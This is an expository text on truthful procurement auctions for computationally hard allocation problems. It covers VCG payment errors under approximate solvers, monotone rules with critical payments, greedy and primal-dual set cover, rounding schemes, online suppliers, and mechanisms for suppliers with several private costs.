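A solver that always gets within 1% of the optimum can still get VCG payments wrong enough to give suppliers a reason to lie. Paul Milgrom and Ilya Segal, who worked on the auction in which the US government bought broadcasting rights back from television stations, explain why in *Clock Auctions and Radio Spectrum Reallocation* (2020). A station's VCG price is the difference between two totals, one computed with the station and one without it, and each total would have summed the values of about 2,000 stations. A 1% error in one total is worth 20 average stations, and all of it goes into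 the price of a single station, which should be on the order of one station's value.

Five hundred separate copies of the small instance have 2,000 tasks, 2,500 suppliers and an optimal cost of 6,000. Exact VCG pays each of the 1,000 winners 7. If the run without a particular winner stops 1% above its optimum, its total is about 60 too high, and that winner gets about 67 instead of 7. If instead the run with all the bids stops 1% above its optimum, the payment formula subtracts about 60 too much from every winner's payment, and the winners would owe the buyer money. To get each price right to within 10%, both totals would have to be accurate to about 0.01%.

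The two errors would cancel if both runs missed the optimum by the same amount. A solver that starts the second run from the first run's answer may come close to that, but it isn't guaranteed. The solver's reported accuracy doesn't show whether the errors cancel, because it can be 1% in either case. These errors don't necessarily let a supplier work out which lie would be profitable, because it would have to predict where the solver will stop. But they can leave an honest supplier paid less than its costs, and a supplier who fears that has a reason to bid high or stay out.

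## Guarantees when each supplier offers one bundle

Greedy selection failed in the previous section because the buyer set payments with the VCG formula, which left R with a loss of 1 for an honest bid. If every supplier is single-minded, the buyer can keep the greedy rule and change the payments. The same approach works for any selection rule that is *monotone*, meaning that a winner who lowers its bid still wins. The buyer pays each winner its *critical payment*, the highest amount it could have bid and still won, given the others' bids.

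### Why the truthful rules are the monotone ones

The theorem below assumes that losers receive nothing and that any supplier loses if it bids high enough.

**Theorem.** For single-minded suppliers, a selection rule has payments that make it truthful if and only if it is monotone. Each winner then receives its critical payment.

To prove it, we fix every bid except that of supplier i, whose cost is c. Suppose first that the rule is monotone. Then there is a threshold t such that i wins with any bid below t and loses with any bid above it. If i wins, the buyer pays it t. Since i's bid doesn't affect t, that bid only determines whether i earns t − c or nothing. If c is below t, winning is profitable, and an honest bid wins. If c is above t, winning would mean a loss, and an honest bid loses.

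Now suppose the rule has payments that make it truthful. Every winning bid by i must bring the same payment p, because otherwise a supplier whose cost equalled one of the worse-paid winning bids would report a better-paid one. So i wants to win when c is below p and to lose when c is above p. Honesty is best for i at every cost, so an honest bid must win in the first case and lose in the second. The rule is therefore monotone, and p is its threshold. ∎

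VCG is the special case in which the rule finds the exact optimum. In the small instance, P wins with any bid below 7, and its VCG payment is 7.

The assumption that a high enough bid loses holds for every rule with a finite approximation ratio, provided that no supplier is indispensable. A rule with ratio ρ never accepts a bid above ρ times the cost of the cheapest cover without that supplier. This amount is also a crude upper limit on the supplier's critical payment.

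The single-bundle model comes from auctions that sell goods. In *Truth Revelation in Approximately Efficient Combinatorial Auctions*, Lehmann, O'Callaghan and Shoham introduced single-minded bidders, who each want one particular set of goods, and showed that monotone selection with critical payments makes them bid truthfully. They acknowledged that the restriction looks severe, but cited a report by the economist Robert Wilson that bidders for timber rights in New Zealand came close to it, because each typically wanted all the locations in one area. They left an exact characterisation of the truthful mechanisms to later work.

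The three described the case of one buyer and many sellers as symmetric. They were right about incentives, and the first half of the proof above, from monotone to truthful, is their result with the signs reversed. But the approximation ratios differ. Their best greedy rule for selling ranks each bid by its price divided by the square root of the bundle's size. With k goods, the resulting welfare can be smaller than the optimum by a factor of √k, and no polynomial-time algorithm does essentially better unless NP = ZPP, which most theorists believe is false. For 1,000 goods that factor is about 32, whereas the greedy rule for buying 1,000 tasks costs at most about 7.5 times the optimum.

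In *Frugality ratios and improved truthful mechanisms for vertex cover*, Elkind, Goldberg and Goldberg describe the buying version of the theorem as well known. They credit Calinescu with the first polynomial-time truthful auction for vertex cover, the case in which every task has exactly two bidders. Calinescu developed this auction, which uses the greedy rule, mainly for general set cover.

### Payments when the selection is random

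Some rules use random choices, so a bid determines only a probability of winning. Let x(b) be the probability that i wins with bid b, the other bids being fixed. The expected payment that makes honesty best on average is

p(b) = b·x(b) + ∫ x(t) dt, with the integral running from b upwards.

To see where it comes from, let U(c) = p(c) − c·x(c) be the expected profit of an honest supplier with cost c. If that supplier bids b instead, it earns p(b) − c·x(b), which equals U(b) + (b − c)·x(b). Truthfulness requires U(c) to be at least this large. The same must hold with b and c exchanged, so for any b above c,

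(b − c)·x(b) ≤ U(c) − U(b) ≤ (b − c)·x(c).

It follows that x(b) ≤ x(c), so a higher bid can't raise the chance of winning. Letting b approach c also shows that U falls by x(c) for each unit of extra cost. A supplier with a prohibitive cost never wins and earns nothing, so U(c) is the integral of x from c upwards. The payment is this integral plus c·x(c).

If x is 1 up to a threshold t and 0 beyond it, the formula gives b + (t − b) = t, the critical payment again. *Greedy Algorithms for Combinatorial Auctions* (Kesselheim, 2020) presents the selling version, Myerson's lemma, in which a bidder pays its bid times its probability of winning, *minus* an integral over lower bids.

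Suppose a buyer always accepts a bid below 4, accepts a bid between 4 and 8 half the time, and rejects anything higher. To make honest bidding optimal on average, the buyer should pay a supplier with a cost of 3 an average of 3 + 1 + 2 = 6. A supplier with a cost of 5 should receive 2.50 + 1.50 = 4 on average, which the buyer can arrange by paying 8 whenever it accepts. The buyer could also toss a coin before looking at the bid to choose a threshold of 4 or 8. The average payments are the same, and honest bidding is optimal whichever threshold is chosen. *An O(log log n)-approximate budget feasible mechanism for subadditive valuations* (2025) uses the standard name for this stronger property, *universally truthful*. Paying a flat 6 to the supplier with a cost of 3 is truthful only in expectation.

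The formula also works if x(b) is a share of the job, as in the split awards of *Beyond Winner-Take-All Procurement Auctions*.

### Greedy set cover

In each round, the greedy algorithm accepts the bid with the lowest price per newly covered task, breaking ties by an order of suppliers fixed before the auction.

The rule is monotone, meaning that a winning supplier still wins if it lowers its bid. Suppose supplier i wins in round 5, and the algorithm runs again with a lower bid from i. Until it accepts i, it accepts the same other suppliers in the same order as before. If it hasn't accepted i before round 5, i's price per new task is the lowest in that round, so i still wins.

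The argument extends to a supplier that conceals part of its bundle, if doing the whole bundle costs it no more than doing a part. If supplier i offers more tasks at the same price, its price per new task is never higher, so it is selected no later. Its critical payment for the full bundle is therefore at least as high as for any part of it, and it gains nothing by concealing tasks. A supplier that claimed a task it couldn't do would fail to deliver it.

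To find the ratio, divide the price of each accepted bid equally among the tasks it newly covers. These charges add up to the total cost. Now take any bundle in the optimal allocation, with price B and d tasks, and look at its tasks in the order in which greedy covers them. Just before greedy covers the first, the whole bundle is available at B/d per new task, so the charge on that task is at most B/d. When d − 1 tasks remain, the next charge is at most B/(d − 1), and so on up to B for the last one. The charges on the bundle therefore come to at most

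B·(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/d).

The sum in brackets is the harmonic number H(d), where d is the size of the largest bundle. Every task belongs to some bundle in the optimal allocation, so the greedy allocation costs at most H(d) times the optimum. H(2) is 1.5, H(4) is about 2.08, and H(1,000) is about 7.49.

Greedy can lose this much. Let one supplier offer all four tasks for 12.01, and let four others offer one task each for 3, 4, 6 and 12. The large bundle costs just over 3 per task, so greedy takes the single task for 3. The large bundle now costs just over 4 per remaining task, so greedy takes the one for 4, then the one for 6 and finally the one for 12. It spends 25 where 12.01 would have been enough.

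To compute winner i's payment, the buyer reruns greedy once without i. In each round, the buyer records the accepted bid's price per newly covered task, r, and the number of i's tasks still uncovered when the round began, n. Supplier i could have won in that round with any bid up to r·n, so its critical payment is the largest r·n over all rounds. The buyer needs as many runs as under VCG, but each run takes only a modest number of comparisons.

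In the small instance, greedy takes R, S and T at a cost of 13, against the optimum of 12. Without R, greedy would take P first, at 3 per task, while both of R's tasks remained, so R could have bid up to 6 and still won. Without S, greedy would take R, then T, then P at 6 for task a alone, so S could also have bid up to 6, and by symmetry so could T. The buyer pays each of them 6, for a total of 18, whereas it would have paid 14 under VCG. R now makes a profit of 1 by bidding its cost, and it would lose the job by bidding 7, the overbid that was profitable under the VCG formula.

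The extra social cost is about 8% and the extra payment about 29%, but the second doesn't follow from the first. In the example with the four single tasks, greedy more than doubles the social cost but pays almost the same total as VCG. Its critical payments are 3.0025, about 4.003, 6.005 and 12.01, a total of 25.02, while VCG would choose the large bundle and pay its owner 25.

### Primal-dual set cover

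Greedy's guarantee weakens as bundles grow. A different algorithm has a guarantee that depends on how many bundles contain the same task, whatever the size of the bundles. Its name, *primal-dual*, refers to a pair of linear programs, but the buyer can run it as simple bookkeeping:

1. Give each bid a balance equal to its price, and put the tasks in an order chosen before the bids arrive.
2. For each task in turn, find the lowest balance among the bids that contain it, and subtract that amount from all of those bids. Call the amount the task's charge.
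3. Accept every bid whose balance has reached zero.

Each task ends up in an accepted bundle, because step 2 brings at least one balance to zero. (If a task already belongs to an accepted bundle, its charge is zero and nothing changes.)

The price of an accepted bid equals the sum of the charges on its tasks. If no task appears in more than f bundles, each charge contributes to the prices of at most f accepted bids, so the accepted bids cost at most f times the sum of all charges. The optimal allocation costs at least that sum, because it covers every task and each bid's price is at least the sum of the charges on its tasks. The approximation ratio is therefore at most f, which is 2 for vertex cover.

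The monotonicity argument is similar to the one for greedy. If i bids 1 less, its balance stays 1 lower and the other balances stay the same until i's balance reaches zero, which happens no later than before. Critical payments are even simpler than for greedy. The payment to i is the sum of the charges on the tasks in its bundle when the algorithm runs without i. Elkind, Goldberg and Goldberg use the vertex cover version, which is the local ratio algorithm of Bar-Yehuda and Even, and point out that the order of the tasks must not depend on the bids.

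In the small instance, with the tasks in alphabetical order, the charge on a is 4, which brings S to zero and leaves P with 2. The charge on b is then 2, which brings P to zero and leaves R with 3. The charges on c and d are both 3. The algorithm accepts S, P, R and Q.

| Rule | Winners | Guaranteed ratio here | Social cost | Buyer pays |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exact optimum (VCG) | P, Q | 1 | 12 | 14 |
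| Greedy | R, S, T | 1.5 | 13 | 18 |
| Primal-dual | P, Q, R, S | 2 | 21 | 30 |

Greedy does better here, as expected from its guarantee, because the bundles contain only two tasks. With bundles of 1,000 tasks and three bids per task, the guarantees would be about 7.49 for greedy and 3 for primal-dual.

The primal-dual result looks silly, because S and R add nothing to a cover that already contains P and Q. The obvious repair is to go back through the accepted bids, latest first, and drop any that the others make unnecessary. That would leave P and Q, the optimum. Unfortunately it also destroys monotonicity. Consider five other suppliers:

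| Supplier | Tasks | Bid |
| --- | --- | --- |
| F | 1, 2 | 3 |
| G | 1, 3, 5 | 4 |
| H | 2, 3, 4 | 5 |
| J | 4 | 3 |
| K | 5 | 10 |

With the tasks in numerical order, the algorithm accepts F, G and J, and it can't drop any of them. If F lowers its bid to 1, the first charge falls to 1 and G keeps a balance of 3. The charge on task 3 therefore takes 3 rather than 1 from H, so H's balance reaches zero before J's does at task 4. The algorithm now accepts F, G and H. It needs H for task 4 and G for task 5, and together they cover both of F's tasks. The clean-up therefore drops F, so F loses the job by lowering its bid. A buyer who wants truthful bids has to leave out the clean-up and pay for work it doesn't need.

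Minooei and Swamy note that other 2-approximation algorithms for vertex cover, including some that round the solution of a linear program, are already monotone or become monotone with small changes.

### Buying identical units

Suppose the buyer needs a quantity of one product, and each supplier offers a single lot that the buyer must take whole or leave. The buyer wants the cheapest lots that reach the required quantity. This covering version of the knapsack problem is NP-hard, but only because the numbers can be very large. For every quantity from zero up to the target, a program can store the cheapest way of buying at least that much, updating the list one supplier at a time. With 100 suppliers and a target of 10,000 units, this takes about a million steps, so the buyer can run VCG. But each extra digit in the target multiplies the work by ten. Such an algorithm is *pseudopolynomial*,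 meaning that its running time is polynomial in the size of the numbers but not in the number of digits needed to write them.

A second table instead stores the most units that can be bought for each possible total cost. It is short if the prices are small whole numbers, so the standard approximation rounds all prices to multiples of a fixed amount and solves the rounded problem exactly. Making this amount smaller gives a longer table and a better answer.

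The standard method causes a problem because it uses the bids to choose the rounding unit. Suppose it rounds every price up to a multiple of one tenth of the largest bid, and the buyer needs ten units.

| Supplier | Units offered | Bid | Rounded, U bids 100 | Rounded, U bids 90 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| U | 8 | 100 or 90 | 100 | 90 |
| V | 1 | 10 | 10 | 18 |
| W | 1 | 10 | 10 | 18 |
| X | 5 | 63 | 70 | 63 |
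| Y | 5 | 54 | 60 | 54 |

When U bids 100, U, V and W together appear to cost 120 and X and Y 130, so U wins. When U bids 90, the first group appears to cost 126 and the second 117, so U loses. U's lower bid changed how the algorithm rounded everyone else's prices. Finer rounding makes such reversals smaller but doesn't rule them out.

*Approximation Techniques for Utilitarian Mechanism Design* (Briest, Krysta and Vöcking, 2011) gives a general method for turning a pseudopolynomial algorithm into a monotone one that comes within any chosen percentage of the optimum. The method fixes the rounding in advance and tries every scale. Let n be the number of suppliers and δ the permitted loss, say 1%. In a version suited to buying, the algorithm takes each power of two, 2^k, excludes all bids above it, rounds the rest up to multiples of δ·2^k/(2n), and finds the cheapest sufficient set of lots at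 the rounded prices. It then chooses the set with the lowest rounded total across all scales.

This rule is monotone because no supplier can affect another's rounded price. If a winner lowers its bid, then at every scale the rounded total of each set that contains it falls or stays the same, and the totals of all other sets don't change. The set that was best before still beats every set without that supplier, so the supplier still wins.

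Let 2^k be the smallest power of two that is at least the highest bid in the optimal set. It is less than twice that bid, and therefore less than twice the optimal cost. Rounding adds at most δ·2^k/(2n) for each of at most n suppliers, or δ·2^k/2 in total, which is less than δ times the optimal cost. The algorithm chooses a set whose rounded total is no higher than the optimal set's, and the real cost of the chosen set is no higher than its rounded total. Its social cost is therefore at most (1 + δ) times the optimum.

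With 100 suppliers and a loss of 1%, no rounded price exceeds 20,000 rounding units. The table therefore has at most 2 million entries, and filling it takes about 200 million steps per scale. The number of scales grows only with the number of digits in the bids. Computing the same tables without a given winner yields that winner's critical payment.

Briest and colleagues apply their method to knapsack, scheduling with deadlines and finding short paths under a constraint. The best earlier truthful mechanism for selling identical units to single-minded bidders guaranteed only half the optimum. However, the method needs a pseudopolynomial algorithm, and set cover doesn't have one unless P = NP, because it is NP-hard even when all prices equal 1.

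### What honesty costs beyond the limits of computation

For the problems in this section, requiring truthfulness does not worsen the worst-case approximation ratio. The greedy cover has the same logarithmic ratio whether suppliers are honest by nature or because of the payments, and no polynomial-time algorithm can improve on it substantially unless P = NP. Primal-dual has ratio f with or without the truthfulness requirement, and the rounding scheme can come as close to the optimum as the buyer likes. Kesselheim notes that truthful and ordinary approximation also match when selling to single-minded bidders, but adds that there are other settings where they differ.

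The monotonicity requirement can raise the buyer's cost on ordinary inputs, and a worst-case ratio doesn't measure that increase. Briest and colleagues observe that most known approximation techniques aren't monotone. The buyer can't use the clean-up step, which would have reduced the primal-dual cost in the small instance from 21 to 12. An exact solver that stops at a time limit may not be monotone either, because a lower bid can change its search. So a buyer may have to replace its best software with an algorithm that has a proven ratio but finds a more expensive allocation.

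There are some ways around this. A descending clock auction, which the US used to buy back television spectrum, rejects expensive offers one at a time and is also monotone. Convex decomposition, a randomised technique, also applies to single-minded suppliers, but it matters more when suppliers have several private costs.

### Suppliers who arrive over time

All the rules so far need every bid before they choose. If suppliers arrive one by one and the buyer must answer each immediately, the buyer can easily ensure truthfulness by naming a price before hearing the supplier's cost. The supplier accepts if the price covers that cost. *Procurement Auctions via Approximately Optimal Submodular Optimization* (2024) shows how to turn a broad class of online algorithms into such posted-price mechanisms. The mechanism buys exactly what the algorithm would have bought had it known the costs, so private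 information causes no further loss. In this setting, the buyer maximises the value of its purchases minus their cost and may decline any seller.

A buyer who must have the work done, and must hire or reject each supplier before seeing the next, can't guarantee any finite ratio to the offline optimum. With one task and two suppliers, the first might ask for 1. The second might then ask for 0.001 if the buyer has hired the first, or a million if the buyer has waited. Randomizing doesn't help, because for any fixed probability of hiring the first supplier, a low enough or high enough second price makes the expected ratio arbitrarily large. The ratio is still unbounded if the buyer knows that the two arrive in random order.

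Recent work therefore changes the task, for example by letting the buyer choose again in every period. In *Edge AI Inference as a Service via Dynamic Resources from Repeated Auctions*, Ji, Zhao and colleagues study a company that rents computing time on other people's devices, such as home servers and routers, to run AI models for its users. Every 15 minutes, participating devices bid a price, and the company picks winners without knowing the next round's bids. A winner that didn't win the previous round has to restart and load the models again, which adds a switching cost.

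The algorithm keeps its current winners until the other costs accumulated since the last switch exceed a fixed multiple of that switch's cost, then selects winners again. This keeps switching costs and other costs in proportion. The total social cost, which here also includes communication and the models' errors, stays within a constant factor of the offline optimum.

The payments follow the integral formula, so the company has to compute each winner's probability of winning at higher bids. This takes seconds, while choosing the winners takes tens of milliseconds.

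On a testbed with real devices and recorded workloads, the mechanism's social cost was 30–49% below that of state-of-the-art methods and 55–70% below that of simpler baselines. These comparisons are with other online methods, so they don't measure how far the mechanism is from the offline optimum. For example, if another method's social cost is 3.3 times the optimum, a mechanism that reduces it by 40% still has about twice the optimal cost.

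Another way is to let the buyer stop when its money runs out and measure the value it has bought. Prices then have to adapt to what the buyer learns. *A Competitive Posted-Price Mechanism for Online Budget-Feasible Auctions* (2025) considers a buyer who fixes a price per unit of value before any sellers arrive. The sellers all offer one unit of value at the same cost, which may be the whole budget, half of it, a quarter of it, and so on. Any fixed price is wrong for most of these costs. With n sellers, the offline optimum can be (log n)/2 times the value the buyer gets, which is five times with 1,024 sellers.

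Mechanisms that adjust their prices can achieve a constant factor when sellers arrive in random order, but the proven constants are large. The mechanism in *Repeated Descent* randomly runs one of three truthful mechanisms, designed for small, medium and large markets, with probabilities 80/1,046, 326/1,046 and 640/1,046. These guarantee 1/80, 1/326 and 1/640 of the optimal value, respectively, in the markets they are designed for. In any market, the buyer therefore gets at least 1/1,046 of the offline optimum on average. This bound shows that a constant factor is achievable but doesn't predict how well the mechanism will perform.

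Repeating the auction also weakens the truthfulness guarantee. Ji, Zhao and their co-authors prove truthfulness for each auction separately, which doesn't rule out a device underbidding in one auction to be a cheaper choice in the next, when the company no longer has to pay to switch to it. *Incentivizing and Orchestrating Cloud-Edge LLM Speculative Decoding via Auctions*, by Ji, Jiao and colleagues, presents a related design that guarantees each device a minimum number of wins so that it keeps taking part. They acknowledge that favouring past losers may distort incentives. Their mechanism is truthful in expectation within each auction, and its average cost per period approaches that of making the best choice in each period separately. This benchmark is weaker than the offline optimum, which can accept a worse choice now to save on later periods.

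## Guarantees and limits when a supplier has several private costs

A firm that owns several warehouses has a private cost for each. The fast mechanisms for single-minded suppliers aren't truthful for such a firm, because their payments only deter lies about a single cost. Mechanisms that are both fast and truthful for suppliers with several costs exist for only a few problems. When Minooei and Swamy began studying the subject in 2012, the table of truthful approximations in the textbook *Algorithmic Game Theory* had a blank entry for procurement auctions.

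Minooei and Swamy assume that a supplier's costs add up, so a firm that provides two warehouses bears the sum of their costs. This assumption excludes suppliers who save money by combining jobs, such as a haulier who carries two loads together.

### Weak monotonicity

Fix the other suppliers' bids and look at supplier i. Two reports that win i the same work must also earn it the same payment, or it would always send the better-paid one. So each set of work A has a price p(A). Suppose that i gets A when it reports costs c, and B when it reports c'. If c is the truth, honesty requires

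p(A) − c(A) ≥ p(B) − c(B).

If c' is the truth, it requires

p(B) − c'(B) ≥ p(A) − c'(A).

Adding the two inequalities removes the payments and leaves

c(A) − c(B) ≤ c'(A) − c'(B).

This condition is called *weak monotonicity*. If a change in its report moves a supplier from A to B, then its reported cost for A minus its reported cost for B must not have fallen. For a supplier with one cost, this reduces to the rule that a winner who lowers its bid still wins. Every truthful mechanism is weakly monotone. The converse also holds when the possible costs form a convex set, as they do if each cost can be any non-negative number. In that case, a designer can check the selection rule for weak monotonicity without considering payments.

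It follows that if a supplier lowers its price on everything it has won and raises its price on everything else, it must win exactly the same work, which is useful in proofs.

### Two nodes are enough to break the standard algorithms

In vertex cover, each task is a link between the two nodes that can do it. The primal-dual algorithm is truthful and costs at most twice the optimum if each node has its own owner. Minooei and Swamy show that it fails once a firm owns two nodes. Their example has four nodes in a line, with the links 1–2, 2–3 and 3–4 as tasks, and one firm owns nodes 1 and 4.

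| | Node 1 | Node 2 | Node 3 | Node 4 | Hired |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First report | 20 | 30 | 21 | 10 | 1, 2, 4 |
| Second report | 10 | 30 | 21 | 6 | 1, 2, 3 |

With the first report, link 1–2 uses up node 1's balance of 20 and leaves node 2 with 10. Link 2–3 then uses up node 2 and leaves node 3 with 11. Node 4 has only 10, so it runs out first on the last link. With the second report, link 1–2 takes only 10 from node 2. Link 2–3 then takes 20 from node 3, leaving it with 1, so node 3 runs out before node 4 and the firm loses a job even though it lowered both its prices.

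No payments can make this allocation rule truthful, because the extra payment for node 4 would have to be both at least 10 and at most 6. If it were less than 10, a firm with costs of 20 and 10 would report 10 and 6 instead. If it were more than 6, a firm with costs of 10 and 6 would report 20 and 10. For example, suppose the mechanism uses the critical payments for single-minded suppliers and a firm's true costs are 10 and 6. An honest report wins node 1 at a price of 30, for a profit of 20. If the firm claims that node 1 costs 20, it still receives 30 for node 1 and also wins node 4 at a price of 11, so its profit rises to 25.

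If the nodes had separate owners, the same chain of effects would do no harm, because the owner of node 1 wouldn't care what happened to node 4. Minooei and Swamy find the same failure in a primal-dual algorithm that raises all the charges at once, and in algorithms that solve a linear program and round the result.

### Facility location: a lottery that imitates an exact optimum

The best result for suppliers with several private costs concerns facility location. A buyer needs warehouses from which to serve its customers. Each firm owns several possible warehouses and privately knows the cost of opening each one. The costs of connecting customers to warehouses are public and behave like distances. The social cost is the sum of the opening and connection costs.

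Suppose there are three warehouses, each costing 2 to open, and three customers. Each customer is at distance 3 from a different warehouse and at distance 1 from the other two. Firm G owns warehouses 1 and 2, and firm H owns warehouse 3. The total cost is 2 + 1 + 1 + 3 = 7 with one warehouse open and 4 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 7 with two, so the optimum is 7. The mechanism of Minooei and Swamy has four steps.

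1. *Solve the linear relaxation.* The buyer lets warehouses be partly open, which turns an NP-hard problem into a linear program that a computer can solve in polynomial time. In the example the solution opens each warehouse halfway and serves each customer half from each of its two near warehouses. The cost is 3 for opening and 3 for connections, a total of 6.
2. *Compute VCG payments for the fractional solution.* Without G, the buyer would have to open warehouse 3 fully, at a total cost of 7. The costs that G doesn't bear in the chosen solution are 1 for H's half-open warehouse and 3 for connections, so G's payment is 7 − 4 = 3. Without H the cost would also be 7, and H's payment is 7 − 5 = 2.
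3. *Turn the fractional solution into a lottery.* The buyer finds a lottery over real allocations that opens each warehouse with a probability equal to its fraction, and whose average connection cost is at most ρ times the fractional one. In the example, three allocations open one warehouse and three open two. Drawing each of the six with probability 1/6 opens every warehouse half the time. The average connection cost is 4, within the limit of 6 that ρ = 2 allows.
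4. *Draw, and scale the payments.* Each firm receives its payment from step 2, multiplied by the reported cost of the warehouses it actually opens and divided by its reported cost in the fractional solution. G receives 3 for each warehouse it opens, and H receives 4 if it opens its own.

On average, G opens one warehouse and receives 3, and H opens half a warehouse and receives 2. These averages match the figures from step 2, as they do for any reports, so a firm's average profit always equals its profit under fractional VCG. Reporting true costs maximizes that profit because the linear program finds the exact optimum over all fractional allocations, so the mechanism is truthful in expectation. A firm that could foresee the draw might still gain by inflating its price for the warehouse about to open. A firm that reports its true costs never loses money, whatever the draw.

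The lottery's average opening cost equals the fractional opening cost, and its average connection cost is at most ρ times the fractional connection cost. Its average social cost is therefore at most ρ times the fractional optimum, which never exceeds the cost of the optimal allocation. In the example, the lottery costs 3 + 4 = 7, which happens to be optimal.

The lottery in step 3 need not exist for an arbitrary problem. To see why it does for this one, suppose that an opponent gives each warehouse a weight α, possibly negative, and gives all connection costs a common weight β ≥ 0. The buyer must answer with one real allocation whose weighted cost is no higher than the target set by the lottery, which is

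(sum of α · fraction open) + β · ρ · (fractional connection cost).

By linear programming duality, the lottery exists if the buyer has an answer to every choice of weights. An ordinary approximation algorithm provides one, as long as its solutions satisfy

ρ · (opening costs) + (connection costs) ≤ ρ · (optimum of the relaxation).

The buyer runs the algorithm with opening costs α/ρ, or zero where α is negative, and with connection costs multiplied by β. The inequality then holds exactly when the solution meets the target. The buyer also opens every warehouse with a negative weight, which can only lower the weighted cost. An algorithm from 2003 satisfies the inequality with ρ = 2, so the mechanism's ratio is 2.

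Computing the lottery this way relies on the ellipsoid method, which runs in polynomial time but is slow in practice. Lavi and Swamy had earlier used the same kind of decomposition for selling auctions. *Fast Convex Decomposition for Truthful Social Welfare Approximation* (Kraft, Fadaei and Bichler, 2014) replaces the ellipsoid method in Lavi and Swamy's version with a faster procedure that worsens the approximation ratio by a factor of 1 + ε.

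The facility location mechanism avoids the problem that restricted ranges cause in buying problems, because it can open any set of warehouses. If the fractional solution opens each warehouse either fully or not at all, the lottery must open exactly the fully opened ones. The only inaccuracy is in the connection costs, which are public and which the optimal solution also incurs.

Vertex cover has no public cost to which the rounding error can be shifted. Suppose there are three suppliers and three tasks, and each pair of suppliers shares one task that either of them can do. The linear relaxation hires half of each supplier, but covering all three tasks with whole suppliers takes at least two of them. In any lottery over covers, the suppliers' chances of being hired therefore average at least two thirds, so no lottery can hire each supplier with probability one half.

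### Threshold mechanisms for vertex cover

Minooei and Swamy therefore use a cruder method for vertex cover. In a *threshold mechanism*, the buyer computes a threshold t(u) for each node u, using only the bids of suppliers other than u's owner. The buyer then hires every node whose bid is at most its threshold and pays each owner the sum of the thresholds of its hired nodes.

The mechanism is truthful because a supplier's own bids don't affect its thresholds t(u), and its profit is the sum of t(u) − c(u) over its hired nodes. If it bids honestly, it is hired for exactly the nodes where this difference is not negative, which maximizes its profit.

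The thresholds also have to ensure that every task gets done. One way is to give each node u a public weight w(u) and, for each task, hire the one of its two nodes with the lower cost per unit of weight. Then t(u) is the largest value of w(u)·c(v)/w(v) among the nodes v that share a task with u. The two nodes on a task belong to different firms, since a firm that owned both would be indispensable.

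The ratio is 1 + α. Each node u has a heaviest group of neighbours in which no two share a task, and α is the largest value, over all nodes, of that group's weight divided by w(u). Let O be an optimal cover and u a hired node outside it. All of u's neighbours must be in O, or O would leave a task undone. One of these neighbours, v, determined u's threshold, so c(u) is at most w(u)·c(v)/w(v). We charge this amount to v. The nodes that charge v all lie outside O, so no two of them share a task, and their charges add up to at most α·c(v). The hired nodes outside O therefore cost at most α times the optimum, and those inside O cost at most the optimum.

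With equal weights, the ratio is at most one more than the largest number of tasks at any node. Unequal weights can lower it. For example, if one node shares a separate task with each of nine others, equal weights give a ratio of 10, while giving the central node a weight of 3 lowers it to 4. In general, Minooei and Swamy achieve a ratio of 1 + λ, where λ is the largest eigenvalue of the network's adjacency matrix (the table with a 1 for each pair of linked nodes and a 0 elsewhere).

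In the small instance with suppliers S, P, R, Q and T, the threshold mechanism with equal weights selects R, S and T at a social cost of 13 and pays each 6. Greedy gives the same result. If P buys T, the greedy rule's truthfulness proof no longer applies, but the threshold mechanism stays truthful and still pays 6 for T's work. Under VCG the same merger raised P's payment from 7 to 9. In the threshold mechanism, each node's threshold depends only on its neighbours' bids, so two firms that share no task gain nothing by merging.

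### Splitting the network

A ratio that grows with the number of tasks per node is poor when some nodes have hundreds of tasks. Minooei and Swamy improve on it by cutting the network into pieces in which each firm has only one node. Suppose each firm owns at most r nodes. The buyer picks one node at random from each firm, keeps the tasks whose two nodes were both picked, and repeats with fresh picks until every task has appeared in a piece. Each firm has a single cost in each piece, so the buyer can run the primal-dual algorithm there with its ratio of 2. A node's threshold is the highest it gets in any piece, and the buyer hires every node that wins in some piece.

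The result is still a threshold mechanism, because the picks don't depend on the bids and each piece contains at most one node per firm. Two pieces are enough for the four-node line, one with nodes 1, 2 and 3 and the other with nodes 2, 3 and 4. Node 1 isn't in the second piece, so its price no longer affects whether node 4 wins.

The optimal cover for the whole network also covers each piece, so the hired nodes in each piece cost at most twice the optimum, and the total over k pieces is at most 2k times the optimum. A random pick keeps a given task with probability at least 1/r², so after k rounds the expected number of tasks still missing is at most the number of tasks times (1 − 1/r²)^k. This falls below 1 after about r² times the logarithm of the number of tasks rounds. The ratio is therefore of order r² log n, where n is the number of nodes.

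If each firm owns at most two nodes and there are 5,000 tasks, about 30 pieces suffice and the guarantee is about 60, compared with 2 if every node had a separate owner. The equal-weights mechanism has a better guarantee than 60 when every node has fewer than 60 tasks. The splitting method can't be improved much, because some networks in which every firm owns two nodes need at least about log n such pieces to cover them. For planar networks, which can be drawn without any links crossing, a different way of splitting lowers the ratio to order r log n.

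The random splitting would also work for tasks with three bidders from different firms. But a pick keeps all three with probability only 1/r³, so the guarantee gets worse as the number of bidders per task grows.

Nobody appears to have improved the r² log n guarantee by the end of 2026. Christodoulou, Koutsoupias and Kovács (2021), in *Truthful allocation in graphs and hypergraphs*, still cite it as the treatment of the problem. *Designing Local Distributed Mechanisms* (2024) presents a newer truthful vertex cover mechanism with ratio 2, but each participant owns only one node.

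### Lower bounds that combine truthfulness and computing time

Truthfulness alone causes no loss, because VCG minimises social cost exactly. Limited computation alone causes only the loss that ordinary approximation algorithms face. Any further loss must come from requiring both truthfulness and polynomial running time. Nisan and Ronen proved such a loss for mechanisms that use VCG payments. For truthful mechanisms in general, nobody appears to have proved a computational lower bound specific to minimising social cost in procurement. The gap between the ratios 2 and r² log n for vertex cover may therefore be partly unavoidable for truthful mechanisms, or it may exist only because nobody has found a better one.

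The closest procurement results concern other problems. *Truthful Multi-unit Procurements with Budgets* (Chan and Chen, 2014) proves a gap of order ln n for a buyer who maximises value within a fixed budget. *Complexity of Auctions with Interdependence* (Loiseau, Mauras and Xu, 2026) shows that optimising the ratio of a truthful mechanism is NP-hard for a single job when one supplier's cost depends on what the others know.

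Selling auctions do have computational bounds of this kind. *The Computational Complexity of Truthfulness in Combinatorial Auctions* (Dobzinski and Vondrák, 2012) considers bidders whose valuations have diminishing returns and short written descriptions. Without the truthfulness requirement, a polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee 1 − 1/e, about 63%, of the optimal welfare. No deterministic truthful polynomial-time mechanism can guarantee welfare within a factor of m^(1/2−ε) of the optimum, for m items and any fixed ε > 0, unless NP = RP, which most theorists doubt. Polynomial-time mechanisms that are truthful only in expectation can't guarantee a constant factor either, under a similar assumption.

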